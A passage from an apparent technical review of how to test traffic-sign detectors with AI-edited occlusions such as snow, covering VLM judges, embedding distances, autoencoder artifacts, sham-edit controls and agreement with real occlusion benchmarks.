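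On real photographs, kappa was even lower, between 0.13 and 0.33, mainly because the judges accepted nearly all of them and so would usually agree by chance. Claude and GPT-4o gave the same answer on about 91% of the real photographs, but their kappa was 0.19.

Gemini might be strict because it detects faults that the other two judges miss. But the task also differed between real and edited pictures. The judges saw each real photograph alone and assessed only the weather. They saw each edited picture next to its original, with input that made clear it had been altered, and also had to check that nothing else had changed. Some of the fall from 0.994 to 0.438 could therefore come from the second criterion or from the information that the picture was edited.

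Ruck and colleagues also checked whether judges favoured their own company's editor. They describe the Gemini judge as self-critical because it accepted fewer of Gemini's edits than the jury did on average, but it was strict with every editor. Its acceptance rate was lower than the other two judges' by 24 percentage points for Gemini's edits, 15 for Qwen's, 35 for OpenAI's and 37 for Flux's. These differences don't suggest that it was especially harsh on its own company's editor.

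### When painted snow scores above real snow

Snow generated by Qwen and Flux scored 0.925, slightly above the 0.917 for real snow. The difference is one judgement in 120, too small to need explaining. It is still surprising that the generated snow did so well, because it had to meet an additional criterion.

Ruck's team suggests that the editors may exaggerate. A judge can be unsure about light or patchy snow but not about a thick white covering. The prompt asked the editors for snow that was both falling and lying on horizontal surfaces, and the judges were instructed to look for falling or accumulated snow. The edited images, unlike photos of real weather, were in effect made to meet the judges' criteria.

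*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) weakens this explanation somewhat. It includes only the parts of the recordings with intense weather, so very light snow should be rare. But the snow could be either falling or on the ground, and a photograph with only one may look less snowy than a picture with both.

Other automatic scores are similarly biased toward typical-looking pictures. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) examines cases in which a score ranks a typical picture above a less typical one that matches the description better. The same could happen with signs, although nobody seems to have tested it. A thick, clean band of snow might score higher than a thin grey crust, and a tester who kept only the highest-scoring pictures would then remove a common kind of real snow from the test.

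### Checking the judges

Ruck and colleagues didn't compare their jury with people. They recommend using its scores to rank methods, not as an absolute measure of quality. Other researchers have compared VLM judges with people on ordinary edits.

In *VETO* (2026), five people rated whether 300 edits had succeeded, and any two of them agreed on 82.1% of the edits on average. A Gemini judge matched the majority of raters on 87.0% of the edits (kappa 0.60), while a Qwen judge matched it on 71.9% (kappa 0.37). Agreement can also vary with the type of edit. In *ACE-LoRA* (2026), a judge and human experts agreed 85% of the time on which of two edits looked more natural, but the figure ranged from 56% to 97% across six types of edit, with only 15 edits of each type. An average across edit types therefore can't show how well a judge rates a particular occlusion, such as snow.

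Automatic judges can also consistently score too high or too low. *ImageEdit-R1* (2026) had three people and an automatic judge score 100 edits. The judge gave higher marks than people for carrying out the request (3.43 against 2.84 out of 4) and lower marks for preserving the rest of the picture (2.26 against 2.73 out of 3). Its scores still correlated moderately with theirs, at 0.66 and 0.59. This is another reason to trust rankings more than absolute scores.

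Besides agreeing with people, a judge should give the same score when details unrelated to the edit change. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) added irrelevant changes to 1,196 edits and asked five judges to score them again. People and other models checked that these changes left the quality of the edit intact. A small sticker covering at most 4% of the picture moved the ratings of all five judges more than any change to the whole picture, such as its brightness or colour. GPT-5.5's rating for preserved detail moved by almost 2 points out of 10 on average, compared with about 0.9 when it was asked the same question again.

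So judges react to small local changes, which is encouraging for occlusion tests. But a stray logo or watermark near the sign might also affect the score, so testers should crop these out or keep them the same in every picture.

Huang and colleagues also had the judges choose the better of two edits, then choose again with the order swapped. One judge, Qwen 3.5, reversed 60.9% of its choices, compared with 10.5% when it judged the same pair again in the same order. Ruck's team avoided this problem by asking for a yes or no on one edit at a time. They chose this format because earlier research found that irrelevant features reversed about 35% of pairwise choices but only 9% of single scores.

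### Distance from real photographs

The second measure in the Advai study compares pictures by their embeddings and needs no judge. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture, and similar pictures get similar numbers. Ruck's team used CLIP, which produces 768 numbers per picture, and DINOv3, a Meta network trained on pictures without text, which produces 1,024. They then measured how far each edited picture's embedding was from those of the real photographs of the same condition.

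Ordinary distance is a poor choice because some of the numbers vary widely between real photographs and others hardly at all. With a single number, the solution is to count standard deviations from the average. The Mahalanobis distance does the same for many numbers at once, taking account of how they vary together:

$$d_k(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(x-\mu_k)}.$$

Here $x$ is the embedding of the edited picture, $\mu_k$ is the average embedding of the real photographs of condition $k$, such as snow, and $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance matrix of those photographs' embeddings, which measures their spread. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) explains that the formula gives the most weight to the directions in which these embeddings vary least. An unusual building in the edited picture could therefore affect the result more than the snow does.

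Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting a background distance $d_0$, which is the distance to all the reference pictures together. To see why this helps, suppose that the embeddings follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The log-probability density of $x$ among the snow photographs is then

$$\log p_k(x) = -\tfrac12 d_k^2(x) - \tfrac12\log|\Sigma_k| + \text{constant},$$

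and the same holds for the background with $d_0$ and $\Sigma_0$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$d_k^2(x) - d_0^2(x) = 2\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_k(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

The difference therefore measures how much better the picture fits bad weather in general than snow in particular. Anything equally unusual in both cancels out.

In a small example, each photograph has two numbers, one for snowiness and one for the kind of street. Real snow photographs have an average snowiness of 10, with a standard deviation of 2. All bad-weather photographs have an average snowiness of 4, with a standard deviation of 5. The street number averages 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. Two editors each alter the same photograph of an unusual street, which has a street number of 6. The first adds convincing snow, giving a snowiness of 8, and the second adds almost none, giving a snowiness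 of 2.

| Edit | Squared distance to snow | Squared distance to background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing snow | 1 + 36 = 37 | 0.64 + 36 = 36.64 | 0.36 |
| Almost no snow | 16 + 36 = 52 | 0.16 + 36 = 36.16 | 15.84 |

The subtraction completely removes the street's contribution to each distance. Without it, most of the distance would come from the street, and an edit with almost no snow on an ordinary street would score 16, much better than the 37 for convincing snow on the unusual street.

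Ren and colleagues wanted to detect pictures unlike those a network was trained on. In one experiment, only about 120 directions distinguished the unfamiliar pictures from the familiar ones, and the rest added noise to the total. Subtracting the background raised the detection score from 75.0 to 81.1, where guessing scores 50. Most of the gain disappeared for networks trained further on the specific task.

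Ruck's team used a slightly different formula:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(x) = d_k(x) - d_0(x).$$

Because this subtracts the distances rather than their squares, the street's effect no longer cancels exactly. In the example, the edit with almost no snow scores 1.2 on the unusual street but would score 3.6 on an ordinary one. This probably didn't affect the ranking of the six methods much, since they all edited the same 40 photographs.

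Another weakness is that about 900 real photographs per condition were available for fitting, fewer than the 1,024 numbers DINOv3 produces for each picture. A covariance matrix estimated from so few pictures has no inverse, so the formula needs a correction, such as adding a little to every variance, and the size of the correction affects the distances. The Gaussian assumption may also fail. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 networks and found that the method worked much better with some than with others, which they traced to violations of this assumption. Using two networks, as Ruck's team did, is a sensible precaution.

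The distance also measures only part of the second kind of realism. It is computed for one picture at a time, so 100 copies of the same typical snow scene would score very well. To check for variety, a tester has to compare the spread of the edited set with that of the real one.

### Why the two measures disagree

The four image models did better than imgaug and albumentations on CLIP distance, as they had with the jury. Their average distances, where lower is better, were 46.5 for OpenAI, 53.7 for Qwen, 57.8 for Gemini and 99.9 for Flux, compared with 201.5 for imgaug and 299.6 for albumentations. OpenAI had the lowest distance but had come third with the jury.

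OpenAI led only because of the night scenes, where its average distance was 130.3 and Qwen's was 185.0. Over fog, rain and snow alone, Qwen averaged about 10 and OpenAI about 19. With DINOv3, Qwen led even when night was included, with 85.4 compared with OpenAI's 96.8. So there is little evidence that OpenAI's weather was statistically closer to real weather.

The jury accepted 95.8% of Qwen's night pictures, yet they were about 90 times as far from the reference set as real night photographs, which had an average distance of 2.0. Such ratios overstate the difference because the real photographs have distances close to zero. Ruck's team thinks the embeddings respond mostly to overall brightness and colour. Some of Flux's nearly black pictures, which all three judges rejected, were closer to the reference set (distances of 92 to 142) than some accepted night scenes from Gemini and Qwen (337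 to 406). A daytime edit with a blue tint and no visible rain was also close to real rain.

These examples show that a small distance doesn't guarantee a convincing picture, but the large distances at night may still have been correct. The prompt asked for an evening or twilight atmosphere in which objects "should remain clearly visible", while the reference photographs show actual night. An editor that followed the prompt would produce pictures unlike the reference set. The scenes may therefore have looked real, as the judges said, but different from ACDC's nights, as the distances indicated. That difference matters to a tester because a bright twilight is an easier test than a dark road.

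Ruck's team examined the most extreme disagreements and concluded that the jury was better at judging whether a picture looked realistic. That seems fair for the examples they describe, but they inspected the pictures themselves, and only those on which all three judges agreed.

The camera position is another likely source of distance. Sakaridis and colleagues filmed fog, rain and snow from behind the windscreen, but clear days and nights from in front of it. A clear photograph edited to show snow therefore lacks any effect of the glass, and will differ from the real snow photographs even if the generated snow is perfect. The camera position can't explain the gap at night, because the camera was outside for both the clear-day and night images.

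### What a test for snow on signs would need

No published study seems to have applied both measures to snow or stickers on signs, so what follows is inference from the weather results.

The judges and the embedding model should receive a close crop of the sign. A stop sign 160 pixels high takes up about 1% of a 1,920 × 1,080 photograph, so snow over 30% of the sign changes only about 0.3% of the picture. The embedding of the whole picture would hardly change, and a good score would mostly reflect the untouched street. A crop about three times as wide as the sign includes enough of the surroundings to show whether the light matches, and the snow takes up a much larger part of the image.

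Each judge should see the real and edited crops one at a time, in random order and without the original, and say whether the snow looks real. In a separate step, it should compare each edited crop with its original and say whether any letters, edges or nearby objects have changed. People should answer the same questions for at least some of the crops, because a judge's agreement with people on other kinds of edit doesn't carry over to this one.

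The reference photographs are harder to get. They have to show signs that really are covered, and match the edited images in sign size, light and amount of snow. They should include thin and dirty snow as well as thick white bands. General photographs of snowy streets aren't suitable, because an edited sign could be measured as far from them just because the road behind it is dry. A tester who can find only 50 suitable photographs has far too few to estimate how the 768 numbers in each embedding vary together. The tester could reduce each embedding to five or ten numbers, which might discard the information about the snow, or leave out the distance and rely on people and the jury. Stickers need their own reference set, since a realistic sticker has sharp edges and flat colours that would look wrong in snow.

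## Separating the effect of the occluder from the effect of the editing

An edited picture can look real to people and still give a misleading test result, because a vision system may react to changes that people don't see. When an image model adds snow to a stop sign, it usually also smooths away some of the camera's noise, and the tester may have resized the picture twice. If the system misses the sign, the cause may be the snow, the smoothing or both. Editing can also make the sign easier to recognise than it would be under real snow.

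### What editing changes besides adding snow

Most of the unwanted change comes from the diffusion model's encoder and decoder, together called an *autoencoder*, which slightly alter even the parts of a picture that the model does not edit. The autoencoders that *Déjà-VAE* (2026) tested reproduced photographs with a typical error of about 4 to 10 brightness levels out of 255 (28 to 37 decibels in the paper's units).

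The autoencoder loses mostly fine detail. Training minimizes its average error from the original, and the best guess at random camera noise is no noise. Nebioglu and colleagues measured how inpainting changed the mix of coarse and fine detail outside the mask. Encoding and decoding alone reproduced 97.3% of the change, and the diffusion steps added only 1.6%.

Passing a photograph through the autoencoder can strongly affect how software classifies it. One program for detecting AI-generated images labelled 91% of real photographs as fake after this step alone. Its accuracy on a mix of inpainted and real photographs fell from 94.2% to 55.4% when Nebioglu's team restored the original pixels outside the mask. The program had mostly been detecting the re-encoded background and responded little to the painted object.

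Unlike a stop-sign detector, that program was built to find traces of generation, but general-purpose networks pick up the same traces. In *Déjà VAE*, a separate work despite the title, Pandey (2026) passed real photographs through an autoencoder from Stable Diffusion and gave the copies to DINOv3, one of the two networks that Ruck's team used to measure realism. The copies look identical to the originals. A small classifier that read DINOv3's middle layers flagged 98% of them, and one that read only the final layer flagged 50%. The network therefore registers the re-encoding but seems to discard some of that information before its final output, so a detectable trace won't necessarily change what a system recognises.

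Inside the mask, the traces of re-encoding mix with those of generation. *DinoLizer* (Doi, Itier and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate them with a program that marks which 14 × 14 pixel patches of a picture an inpainting model has generated. Developers usually train such programs with two classes, inpainted and not inpainted, but the autoencoder has often re-encoded the background too, so both classes contain the same trace. *DinoLizer* adds a third class for areas that the model re-encoded without changing their content.

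With three classes, the average overlap between the marked areas and the true ones rose from 0.51 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. In a version that left the underlying network frozen, it rose from 0.40 to 0.49. The gains are modest, but they suggest that generated areas carry traces besides those left by the autoencoder.

The team also built a test set of 12,704 pictures from seven image models, and kept the original background in half of them. DinoLizer scored 0.66 on the pictures with original backgrounds and 0.45 on those with regenerated ones. TruFor, an older program, scored 0.63 and 0.11. It looks for areas where a picture's noise doesn't match the surroundings, such as a generated patch among original camera pixels. Pasting the original pixels back around the snow therefore has the drawback of leaving a boundary that a program can find.

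Resizing adds further differences. A crop enlarged from 480 to 512 pixels and shrunk again is slightly blurred, and any sharpening by the editor changes the edges of the letters. Differences in file dimensions can also distort a comparison. Pandey found that in Chameleon, a widely used collection for testing detectors of generated images, every real picture is 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated pictures is. On another collection, Pandey's own detector beat a rival by 4.4 points when the real photographs were shrunk to the size of the generated ones, but lost by 9.7 points when they were cropped to that size. The clean and snowy versions of a sign should therefore have the same dimensions, file format and compression.

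### How much re-encoding costs by itself

The most useful measurements for road signs come from testing whether a program can still read words after a picture is re-encoded. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 6,000 pictures containing 76,126 words that a text-reading program could read correctly. They resized the pictures to fit a 512-pixel square, passed them through various autoencoders, restored the original size and ran the program again. They also ran it on pictures that they had only resized, to separate the effect of resizing from that of re-encoding.

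| Autoencoder | Small words | Large words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | 92.5% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 16.5% | 91.2% | 56.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 56.6% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| FLUX.1 | 70.3% | 98.0% | 87.6% |

Passing images through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL, with no diffusion and no requested edit, made about four in ten words unreadable to the text-reading program. Newer autoencoders keep many more words readable, and nearly all of them preserve large words.

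This is another reason to edit a close crop of the 160-pixel stop sign. In the enlarged crop, the letters are about 57 pixels high, so "STOP" is probably one of the large words. If the tester shrank the whole 1,920-pixel photograph to a width of 512, the letters would be about 14 pixels high, and the editing might do more damage than the snow.

Re-encoding reduces accuracy less on other tasks. Yellapragada, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders*, sorted microscope pictures of tissue into nine types. Accuracy was 96.3% on the originals, 96.0% after re-encoding with Stable Diffusion 3's autoencoder, 94.4% with version 1.5's and 89.2% with one that compresses far more heavily. They used cross-validation, so they may also have trained the classifiers on re-encoded pictures. A classifier trained only on originals could lose more accuracy.

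Re-encoding doesn't always lower the score. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) tested a network on chest X-rays before and after they passed through Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder. The network's score for finding lung lesions fell from 0.766 to 0.728 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), while its score for fluid around the lungs rose from 0.877 to 0.881. *Compressing Sensor Data for Remote Assistance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), which used older compression networks, reports that a detector found more cars in some of the restored driving pictures than in the originals.

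Evidence from training also suggests that re-encoding loses more fine detail than coarse detail. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a classifier trained on ordinary photographs got 73.0% of real test photographs right, and classifiers trained on re-encoded ones got 69.7% to 70.6%. Training on re-encoded photographs lowered accuracy from 51.6% to about 37% when the test pictures contained only fine detail, but only from 64.5% to about 63% when they contained only coarse detail. The editing is therefore likely to harm a system that relies on fine texture more than one that relies on shape and colour.

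Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for a traffic-sign detector. The figures above vary so much with the task, the autoencoder and object size that a tester can't derive a correction from them and has to measure the effect on the system under test.

### Stop signs that only the detector sees

Editing could also make an occlusion test too easy. The main evidence comes from Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, who asked three image models for stop signs that lacked the features people rely on. They chose four such features: shape, colour, text and pattern. A prompt might ask for a square stop sign, a blue one, one with "hello" on it or one painted like a checkerboard, or for several of these changes at once. The team generated 50 pictures for each of the 16 combinations and ran five common object detectors on pictures from six of them: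 the ordinary prompt, each change by itself, and all four together. These are the average detection rates for the two extremes:

| Image model | Ordinary stop sign | All four features changed |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 95% | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 74% | 28% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 98% | 32% |

The detectors still found a stop sign in 88% of DeepFloyd's pictures when only the text was different. The team then asked 82 people whether such pictures showed a stop sign, and 93% of the answers were no.

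The contrast between 88% and 93% is weaker evidence of hidden traces than it looks. A red octagon with "hello" on it looks very much like a stop sign, so a detector that has learned to look for red octagons can report a stop sign without relying on hidden traces. The people may also have applied a strict standard, since they accepted only 65% of the real stop signs. Finally, the two figures come from different sets of pictures. The 88% is an average over all the pictures for that prompt, whereas the people saw three pictures per prompt, chosen from those that had fooled at least one detector.

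The pictures with all four changes are better evidence. People saw a stop sign in only 8% of those from DeepFloyd, while the detectors found one in 32% on average. But YOLOv3 found one in 60% of these pictures and YOLOv5 in none, so whatever made some detectors find a stop sign didn't affect all of them.

Sato and colleagues looked for the cause by training one classifier on ordinary photographs and a second on photographs processed to remove subtle patterns that help a network but mean nothing to people. Both recognised 93% of the ordinary generated signs. With all four features changed, the first classifier recognised 78% and the second 61%, which suggests that subtle patterns account for part of the effect. But most of the difference came from DALL-E 2's pictures, of which the classifiers recognised 70% and 34%. They recognised 98% and 92% of DeepFloyd's, so the second classifier did almost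 as well there without the subtle patterns. Sato's team accepts that its experiments don't settle the cause.

They also tested the pictures on a car. They printed 11 on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and held them in front of the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. Eight of the 11, or 73%, appeared as stop signs on the driver's display. The team had picked pictures that detectors were already confident about, so 73% isn't the rate for generated pictures in general, and the effect was less reliable at other distances. The faintest traces of an autoencoder probably wouldn't survive a cheap printer and a second camera, so the Tesla was more likely reacting to something coarser, such as the general look of a sign.

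None of these experiments involved an occluder, so applying their results to snow is an inference. If the words "stop sign" in a prompt can put evidence of a stop sign into a blue square, they might also put some into the snow meant to hide one. The detector would then find the sign more easily than under real snow, and the measured drop would be too small. Leaving "stop sign" out of the prompt reduces the risk but may not remove it, because an inpainting model also takes the visible part of the sign as input.

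A tester can check whether generated snow contains visual cues of the stop sign it covers by cutting the snow out of the picture and laying it over a plain grey octagon, then doing the same with snow cut from a real photograph. If the detector reports a stop sign more often with the generated snow, that snow contains cues that it shouldn't.

### The controls

The first control is to paste the original pixels back outside the mask. The edited image then differs from the original only in the generated texture, the boundary around it and any part of the sign that the model redrew inside the mask.

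A sham edit measures the effect of the artifacts that editing leaves in an image. The tester runs the same photograph through the same generator with the same mask and settings, but adds no occluder. With an inpainting model, the tester can replace the prompt "wet snow" with "clean red stop sign, white letters", then paste the masked area back the same way as in the snow edit. The result should look like the original photograph, so if the detector does worse on it, the snow can't be the reason.

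In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a control of this kind for edited backgrounds. They kept the animal in each photograph, added noise to the background and had a diffusion model remove the noise without asking for any change. This lowered the accuracy of 16 classifiers by 0.69 to 4.88 points. When they asked for a busier background, accuracy fell by 4.86 to 15.28 points. Yin's team later used a similar control in its "reconstruction only" pictures.

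They call the first loss negligible compared with the second, which is fair for most of the classifiers but not for all:

| Classifier | Drop with busier background | Drop with sham edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without extra training | 15.28 | 4.88 | 10.40 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.35 | 1.97 | 11.38 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4.86 | 0.69 | 4.17 |

CLIP looks more sensitive to the background than ResNet-50 based on the raw drop, but slightly less sensitive after subtracting the drop from the sham edit. Anyone comparing two systems should therefore run the sham edit on both. The diffusion model in this study worked directly on pixels, without an autoencoder, so a sham edit with a latent model could cause a larger drop.

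To measure the effect of hiding part of the sign, the tester can fill the outline of the generated snow with flat grey, using ordinary graphics software. If accuracy falls by 14 points with the grey shape and by 15 with the snow, nearly all the loss comes from hiding that part of the sign. If it falls by only 5 points with the grey shape, something about the snow itself also lowers accuracy. That could be the snow's natural appearance or a flaw introduced by the generator. Testing with snow cut from real photographs would help to determine which.

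Using several generators helps with faults specific to one of them, because each autoencoder leaves distinctive traces. Pandey tried to recognise pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion by measuring how little they changed when passed through an autoencoder a second time. With exactly the right decoder, this caught 94% to 100% of the pictures at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but with nearly identical decoders it caught only 7% to 42%. An error that depends on one decoder's traces will therefore probably disappear when another model generates the same snow. But all these autoencoders smooth away fine detail, so agreement between generators doesn't rule out a fault that they share.

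Pandey's training method suggests a test for that shared smoothing. For each photograph, it includes a blurred version that differs from the original as much as the autoencoder's copy does. A tester can run the detector on both. If it loses as much accuracy on the blurred signs as on the re-encoded ones, it is probably just sensitive to blur, and a slightly dirty or badly focused camera would cause the same loss on the road.

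### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 1,000 photographs of clean stop signs, and the detector finds 960 of the signs. It finds 930 after a sham edit and 780 with generated snow. In percentage points,

$$\underbrace{96-78}_{\text{raw drop}\,=\,18}\;=\;\underbrace{(96-93)}_{\text{editing}\,=\,3}\;+\;\underbrace{(93-78)}_{\text{snow}\,=\,15}.$$

The sham edit lets the tester attribute 3 of the 18 lost points to the editing and 15 to the snow, instead of all 18 to the snow.

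The 3 points are themselves uncertain. A net loss of 30 signs could mean that the detector lost 40 signs and gained 10 that it had missed before. If $b$ is the number lost, $c$ the number gained and $n$ the number of photographs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,},$$

which is 0.7 points here, so the editing probably costs between about 1.6 and 4.4 points. If the detector had lost 200 signs and gained 170, the net loss would be the same, but the range would run from about −0.8 to 6.8. So much change in both directions would also mean that the sham edit was altering the signs a great deal, and the tester should look at the pictures before subtracting anything.

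The split into 3 and 15 also assumes that the two effects add, which means that the editing harms detection as much on a snowy sign as on a clean one. It may do more harm on a snowy sign, because when snow hides the top, the detector may depend on the letters that still show. On a clean sign the detector has plenty of other evidence, so slightly blurred letters hardly matter. The editing can also do less harm on a snowy sign, for instance when it damages only letters that the snow covers.

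A tester can measure this by laying a ready-made snow layer over the 1,000 clean signs with ordinary graphics operations, which need no image model. The tester runs the detector on these pictures, passes their masked area through the autoencoder, and runs the detector again. Suppose it finds 800 signs the first time and 740 the second. Re-encoding then lowers detection on snowy signs by 6 percentage points. If re-encoding the same area of the clean signs lowers it by only 3 points, the effects of snow and re-encoding are not additive. If the 6-point loss also held for the generated snow, the snow would account for about 12 points of the 18-point drop instead of 15.

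### How a sham edit can go wrong

The most likely problem is that the sham edit leaves more visible damage than the edit that adds snow. A model that has to redraw the upper part of a stop sign may misshape the letters or shift the red, as the inpainting models often did in the traffic-sign study by Li, Gao and colleagues. Generated snow would have covered most of that damage, so the subtraction attributes too much of the loss to the editing and too little to the snow. If 20 of the 30 signs lost in the example had garbled letters where solid snow would have covered them, the editing would account for about 1 point and the snow for 17.

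A gentler sham edit can reproduce too little of the editing. If the tester only encodes and decodes the masked area, the letters stay in place, but the picture lacks the traces left by generation, which are the second kind that DinoLizer detects. Running both versions is worthwhile, since the gentle one will usually give a lower estimate of the editing effect than the full one. If the two estimates are 1 and 3 points, the choice between them hardly affects the result.

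The sham edit also has to use the same noise level, guidance strength and output size as the edit that adds the snow, or it will measure the effect of a different editing process. In *ImageNet-E*, four of the 16 classifiers lost less accuracy when the animal was enlarged than they did in the sham edit, which would mean that enlarging the animal itself improved their accuracy. This is probably because the sham edit went through 50 steps of noise, like the background edits it was meant for, while the enlargement went through only 25.

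Hidden class evidence can affect the sham edit too. The sham edit's prompt names the stop sign, so the model may paint an unusually typical one, and the detector might find 970 signs instead of the original 960. The tester could take such a gain as a warning that the generator helps the detector, but could infer little from it about the snow edit if that edit's prompt didn't mention a sign.

Discarding pictures can also invalidate the comparison. If the tester discards 200 of the snowy pictures because they look unrealistic but keeps all 1,000 sham edits, the two scores come from different sets of signs. The tester should calculate all three scores on the 800 signs that remain.

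## Agreement with photographs of real occlusions

After subtracting the effect of the editing, a tester might find that generated snow lowers a detector's score by 15 points. How close the drop from real snow has to be to 15 points depends on what the tester wants to decide.

A carmaker choosing between two detectors needs the one that does better on generated snow to also do better on real snow. An engineer deciding whether to work first on snow or on mud needs the condition that causes more failures in generated images to also cause more in real photographs. Someone who has to state how often a car will miss a snowy sign needs the failure rate on generated images to match the rate on real photographs.

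If failure rates on generated images match those on real photographs, detectors and conditions will also rank in the same order. But either ranking can match when the other ranking and the failure rates do not. Suppose detector A misses 20% of signs under real snow and detector B misses 40%, while under generated snow they miss 5% and 10%. The generated test picks the right detector but understates the failure rates by a factor of four. The edited street scenes of Suryanto and colleagues probably ranked conditions incorrectly, because they made snow look worse than night, while real photographs suggested the opposite.

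### Comparing rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. With five models, swapping two adjacent models in one of two identical rankings gives $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

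The Friedman test handles more than two rankings at once. It treats each type of occluder as a judge that ranks the models. With $m$ judges, $k$ models and an average rank $\bar R_j$ for model $j$, the test computes

$$Q = \frac{12m}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(\bar R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

If the judges ranked at random, every model's average rank would be near the middle and $Q$ would be small. If they all agreed, $Q$ would equal its maximum, $m(k-1)$. Dividing $Q$ by this maximum gives Kendall's $W$, which runs from 0 to 1 and is easier to interpret.

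### Real occluders against boxes and pasted objects

Kassaw and colleagues compared real and artificial occlusion on a large scale. Their dataset, IRUO (Image Recognition Under Occlusion), contains about 88,000 pictures cropped from videos, covering 23 object classes. The labels record whether other things hide none, up to half or more than half of the object.

The team trained 14 model variants on unoccluded pictures and ranked them by accuracy on the real occlusions. The team then ranked the variants again on clean pictures to which a program had added white boxes, black boxes, boxes of random noise, boxes with a zebra print or cut-out objects. None of these occluders came from an image generator.

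With six types of occluder and 14 models, the maximum $Q$ is $6 \times 13 = 78$. The measured $Q$ was 71.0 ($W \approx 0.91$) when up to half of the object was hidden and 65.5 ($W \approx 0.84$) when more than half was. Kassaw's team concluded that artificial occlusions are a reasonable substitute for real ones when comparing models.

The Friedman test is weak support for that conclusion, because it only rejects the idea that the rankings are random. It does so for any $Q$ above about 22.4, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of only 0.14 between pairs of occluders. The test also treats the real occluders the same as the artificial ones. If the five artificial types had agreed perfectly with each other and the real ranking had been unrelated to them, $Q$ would still have been about 56.

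It is more informative to compare each artificial ranking directly with the real one. These Spearman correlations are calculated from the ranks that Kassaw's team published:

| Ranking compared with the real one | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| White boxes | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Black boxes | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Noise boxes | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Pasted objects | 0.81 | 0.81 |
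| Zebra-print boxes | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Most of the correlations are high, but accuracy on clean pictures correlated with accuracy on real occlusions more strongly than accuracy on any artificial occluder did at the lower occlusion level, and more strongly than all but the black boxes at the higher one. Ranking the models by ordinary accuracy would have worked about as well as testing them with artificial occluders. Kassaw and colleagues noticed this pattern and concluded that none of their models had an advantage specific to occlusion. The agreement between real and artificial occlusion may therefore mostly reflect that some models are better at recognising things in general.

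The Vision Transformer (ViT) accounts for part of the disagreement. It ranked eighth when real occluders hid up to half of the object and last with every type of artificial occluder. Without it, the correlations for white, black and noise boxes at that level of occlusion rise to about 0.96, but the correlation for clean pictures is still higher, at 0.98.

The correlations also depend on including weak models. The six models that did best on heavily occluded objects were three versions each of two newer transformers, Swin and DeiT. Among these six, the ranking with pasted objects was close to the reverse of the ranking with real occlusions (a correlation of about −0.75). Their scores on real occlusions were within 3 points of each other, so some of that order may be chance. But a carmaker is more likely to choose between several good systems than between a good one and a bad one.

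### The same ranking with different losses

The failure rates in IRUO agreed much less closely than the rankings. The table shows accuracy for five of the models when up to half of the object was hidden. Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of pictures.

| Model | Clean | Real occluders | Black boxes | Pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin with Mixup | 89.4% | 76.0% | 88.2% | 86.3% |
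| DeiT | 86.2% | 72.9% | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 66.5% | 77.7% | 66.6% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 60.9% | 70.7% | 59.3% |
| ViT | 80.0% | 65.9% | 36.7% | 37.6% |

The best model, Swin with Mixup, lost 13.4 points with real occluders and 1.2 with black boxes. ViT lost 14.1 points with real occluders and 43.3 with black boxes, so black boxes underestimated the loss for Swin and overestimated it for ViT. Across all 14 models, the losses with real occluders were nearly equal, between 13.3 and 15.9 points, while the losses with pasted objects ranged from 1.5 to 42.4. The pasted objects therefore suggested large differences in robustness that hardly existed with real occluders.

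Some of this mismatch may come from differences other than the realism of the occluders. The artificial set uses the clean pictures, but the real occlusions come from other pictures, which may be blurrier or more crowded. The average coverage could also differ between the two sets, because "up to half" is a wide range. IRUO therefore can't show how a black box compares with a real occluder that hides exactly the same part of the same object.

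Kassaw's team also measured how much of the loss on real occlusions people share. Twenty people each classified 200 pictures from a set of 552, after the team had removed blurry and very small images from the set. The human scores below exclude the two people who did worst.

| | No occlusion | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |

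People scored 14.7 points lower on heavily occluded pictures than on clean ones, and the model scored 16.8 points lower on the same pictures. Most of the model's drop therefore also appears in people. The remaining 2.1-point gap is uncertain because each column covers only 184 pictures.

### Generated cars in front of other cars

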